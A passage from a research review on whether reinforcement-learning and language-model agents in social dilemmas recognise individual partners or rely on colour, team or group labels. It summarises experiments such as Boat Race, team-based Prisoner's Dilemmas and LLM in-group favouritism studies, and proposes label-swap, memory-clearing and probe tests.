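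Each learner used either A3C or the more advanced V-MPO algorithm, with or without an LSTM. For each of these four architectures, the researchers trained 44 agents, one of each colour in every community for episodes of two and of eight races. They then tested each agent in 50 episodes with unfamiliar players whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

They measured the result with a discrimination index:

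D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

PC is the number of times the agent shared a boat with a purple cooperator, TD the number with a teal defector, and so on. An agent that rowed with 18 purple cooperators, 16 purple defectors, 9 teal cooperators and 7 teal defectors would have an index of 9 + 9 − 2 − 2 = 14, which is positive because colour affected its choices more than conduct did. An agent that chose purely by colour would score between 28 and 48, one that chose purely by conduct between −48 and −28, and one that chose at random between −10 and 10.

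These are the average scores:

| Agents | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an LSTM | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without an LSTM | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With an LSTM | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With an LSTM | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with an LSTM relied less on colour in the last race than in the first. But the averages appear to combine agents from all communities, which hides large differences between them. The index rose roughly in proportion to the training community's bias. Agents from the most biased communities often chose by colour about as consistently as possible, while those from unbiased communities scored slightly below zero in the last race. No agent came close to choosing purely by conduct, and even V-MPO agents with an LSTM and eight races could not reliably ignore colour.

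A falling index doesn't prove that the agents with an LSTM recognised individuals, because it would also fall if they chose more randomly. Only a strongly negative index would show that they were choosing by conduct.

The agents may also never have learned to use the badge. It covered only four of the figure's 256 pixels, and a race again lasted much longer than the LSTM's training sequences. Colour was much easier to see and required no memory. The experiment therefore shows that agents rely on an easy marker when it predicts behaviour, but not that they would ignore an individual's record if they had one.

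Some agents reacted to a partner while rowing with it. Without an LSTM, the correlation between an agent's flailing and its partner's in the first race was 0.26 for A3C and 0.21 for V-MPO, but with an LSTM it was below 0.1 for both. The agents without an LSTM responded more to their current partner's rowing, yet relied more on colour when choosing their next partner.

### When the label is a team

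In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht divided 30 agents into teams and paired them at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent received the average reward of its own team. It could see only its partner's team number, not the partner's identity or past moves.

Agents in five teams of six quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. They defected against everyone else when the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, but cooperated with outsiders too when it was five times the cost. Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent that doesn't know its partner's team should cooperate only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), where b is the benefit and c the cost. At the higher benefit this threshold is one in three, but the chance with five teams was only about one in five, so agents cooperated with outsiders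 more than the calculation predicts. They could not have been rewarding individuals for past cooperation, because all six members of a team looked the same to them.

In one comparison, every agent was a team of one, so a team number would have identified an individual. These agents earned less than agents in any larger team. They also had no shared reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, but it gives no sign that an individual label is enough for selfish learners.

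The researchers also used Clean Up with six agents. Agents split into two teams of three or three teams of two earned more than six selfish agents or a single team of six. Shared rewards could again explain this without any recognition.

In *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas*, Tilbury and Hoey (2022) proposed letting agents in Clean Up create, join and leave teams. Each agent would have a hidden specialisation, either cleaning or picking apples, which it would have to discover. Tilbury and Hoey expected teams that combined the two specialisations to do better, but their paper describes preliminary work and reports no results. Changeable teams could still help test whether agents respond to an individual or to its team. When a player switches team, its team label changes but its past behaviour does not, so co-players that immediately treat it differently must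 be responding to the team.

Experiments with language models have separated groups from individuals more clearly. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put models into two arbitrary groups for ten rounds of sharing points. Each model then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Without any history of the earlier rounds, the group label typically produced about 2 points of favouritism. Including that history added between about 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of 15 OpenAI models.

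Some favouritism remained when Chen hid the group labels but left the players' names visible. By giving the players new aliases, Chen showed that this remaining favouritism came from recognising named individuals. When a member of the model's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their group. But the models could read each named player's record in their prompts, so they didn't have to keep it in a recurrent state.

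### Tests for individual recognition

One test is to swap two partners' labels in mid-episode while keeping their positions and behaviour the same. An agent that relies on labels should then treat each partner as it previously treated the other. No published experiment with reinforcement learners in a social dilemma appears to have done this.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran a similar test with groups of different language models that had to elect a leader or agree on whom to exclude. They told the models each player's model family, but in some runs they shuffled these labels from the start. They then scored how closely alliances matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. With nine players, three from each of three families, the score in the exclusion game was 0.76 with true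 labels and 0.69 with shuffled ones. Without labels, alliances hardly matched the true families (0.04). The models were clearly following the labels, but the labels identified families, not individuals, and the games were not social dilemmas.

Rachum and colleagues randomised opponents' numbers in Chicken Coop and trained ten new populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy, so the agents learned with unreliable numbers from the beginning. Swapping the numbers after training would instead show whether a trained agent still depends on them.

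One way to test whether an agent recognises individuals is to give all its partners the same label. McKee and colleagues did this in Clean Up, but their anonymous condition also weakened the agents' reputation reward. A better-controlled test would keep the reward the same and use agents trained with uniform labels, because an agent trained with distinct colours might behave oddly just because the new display is unfamiliar.

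In a group, clearing an agent's memory (its recurrent state) would show whether it treats two partners differently because of what it remembers. Khan and colleagues cleared their shaping agent's memory between episodes of Matching Pennies, but that agent had only one opponent. Clearing the memory would also erase everything else the agent remembers, such as where it last saw apples. An experimenter could avoid this by replacing the state with one from a matching episode in which the two partners had swapped behaviour.

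One test is to replace a partner with a look-alike that has the same label but a different strategy. An agent that keeps records should treat the look-alike like the old partner at first, then adjust. Rachum and colleagues in effect ran this test when they gave each untrained agent the identifying number of an agent they had removed. The remaining agents treated each newcomer like its predecessor.

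*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) describes a related test in which the opponent stayed the same but changed its strategy without warning. The learner earned more reward than it would have by always cooperating, so it had evidently noticed the changes. This took several episodes, and sometimes the opponent had changed again by the time the learner adjusted. Because there was only one opponent, the test can show that an agent tracks behaviour but not that it links behaviour to the right individual.

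An experimenter can train a simple second network, called a probe, to predict something about a partner from the agent's internal state. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) used a probe to predict which of three landmarks each of an agent's companions would cover. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a network reconstructed another agent's actions with more than 90 per cent accuracy after ten steps. *Hidden Agenda* (2022) describes agents that were partly trained to predict other players' secret roles from the LSTM state. Because this training encourages the network to store the roles, it can't show that the network would have stored them without it.

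None of these decodes a partner's individual record from the agent's recurrent state. Finding a partner's label there would be weak evidence of recognition, since the label may be in the current observation. A better probe would try to predict, while the red player (for example) is out of sight, whether that player cooperated earlier. The agent might still store this information without using it, so the experimenter would also have to alter that part of the state and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

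Baker's prior-rapport test, in which an agent met both an established partner and a known defector, is probably the closest to a test of individual recognition among reinforcement learners, but Baker didn't swap labels or clear memory.

### What two of the tests would show

An invented example shows how swapping labels and clearing memory work together. Player A has a red label and has cooperated so far, while player B has a blue label and has defected. An agent cooperates with A 80 per cent of the time and with B 30 per cent. It would cooperate 55 per cent of the time with a player it knew nothing about.

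The experimenter runs the two tests separately, each starting from the same point in the episode. These are the cooperation rates to expect at the first meeting afterwards:

| What the agent relies on | Labels swapped: with A | Labels swapped: with B | Memory cleared: with A | Memory cleared: with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remembered record, found by the label | 30% | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| A fixed response to each colour | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
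| What the partner is doing now | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| A remembered record, found by another cue such as position | 80% | 30% | 55% | 55% |

The two tests distinguish the explanations only when their results are combined. After a label swap, an agent that remembers individuals behaves the same as one that has learned to trust the red label. After its memory is cleared, an agent that finds records by label behaves the same as one that finds them by position.

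If many players share the colour that triggers the agent's fixed response, the agent would treat two red players with different records the same. If the colour belongs to a single player, the agent does tell individuals apart, but training stored the response in its weights, as in Chicken Coop, and events during the episode cannot change it.

The first meeting matters because an agent that keeps records will soon correct them. If A continues to cooperate under its new blue label, such an agent should gradually cooperate with it more, whereas an agent with a fixed response to blue would stay at 30 per cent.

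The experimenter also needs enough meetings. Twenty independent first meetings with each player would usually be enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 30 per cent, but distinguishing 80 per cent from 55 per cent would take closer to 100.

### Crossing identity, memory and reward

These tests show what information a trained agent uses. An experimenter could find out what makes agents learn to use it by training separate populations with and without an identity signal, recurrent memory and an added reward for reciprocity, in all eight combinations.

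The game could be a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which four agents form new random pairs each round. Agents with an identity signal would see a random label for their partner, redrawn every episode as in Baker's experiments. For agents without memory, the experimenter would clear the recurrent state after every round, during both training and testing. The added reward would favour helping past cooperators over past defectors. The environment should calculate this reward from the players' true identities, even when the agents can't see them.

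After training, every population would face the same test with one past cooperator and one past defector. Both would cooperate in their last round before the test, so that an agent couldn't pass by copying the last move it saw. The main measure would be the gap between the agent's cooperation rates with the two players.

| Identity signal | Memory | Added reward | What the cell would show |
|---|---|---|---|
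| No | No | No | The baseline; any gap means that an unintended clue gives the partners away |
| Yes | No | No | Whether labels affect overall cooperation when agents can't connect them with a record |
| No | Yes | No | Whether selfish agents respond to how the group as a whole has behaved |
| Yes | Yes | No | Whether recognition and memory are enough for selfish agents to cooperate conditionally |
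| No | No | Yes | How much the reward changes cooperation with everybody |
| Yes | No | Yes | Whether labels add anything to the reward when agents have no record to use |
| No | Yes | Yes | Whether agents make do with matching the group's average conduct |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether agents can learn to use individual records when they are rewarded for it |

The two cells with both a signal and memory matter most. If a gap appears only when agents also have the added reward, selfish agents had the information but no reason to use it. If it appears in both cells, the signal and memory were enough without the added reward. If it appears in neither, the agents may not have learned to see the labels or remember the records, so their failure without the added reward would not be evidence about their incentives. The Boat Race results are hard to interpret because no agent there showed that it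 could use the badges.

Son and colleagues ran part of such a design. They trained agents with and without an identity signal, using histories of one, five or ten moves and no added reward, with 20 populations in each of the six conditions. Identity sharply reduced mutual cooperation when agents saw only one move. With five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent and no longer differed significantly from the rate without identity.

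They explain this by how much each agent has to learn. A defector can choose one cooperative victim and learn to exploit only that one, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Longer histories let agents respond to conduct in general instead. But the experimenters measured how often agents cooperated, not whether they favoured those who had cooperated before. The history was also part of the input, so the agents didn't have to remember it.

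The full design would need several independently trained populations per cell. Ten per cell would mean 80 training runs. Repeating the four cells that have no added reward, with some tit-for-tat players and constant defectors among the training partners, would add 40 more. If selfish agents used the labels in these runs but not in the original ones, the varied partners would have given them a reason to use the labels that they lacked before.
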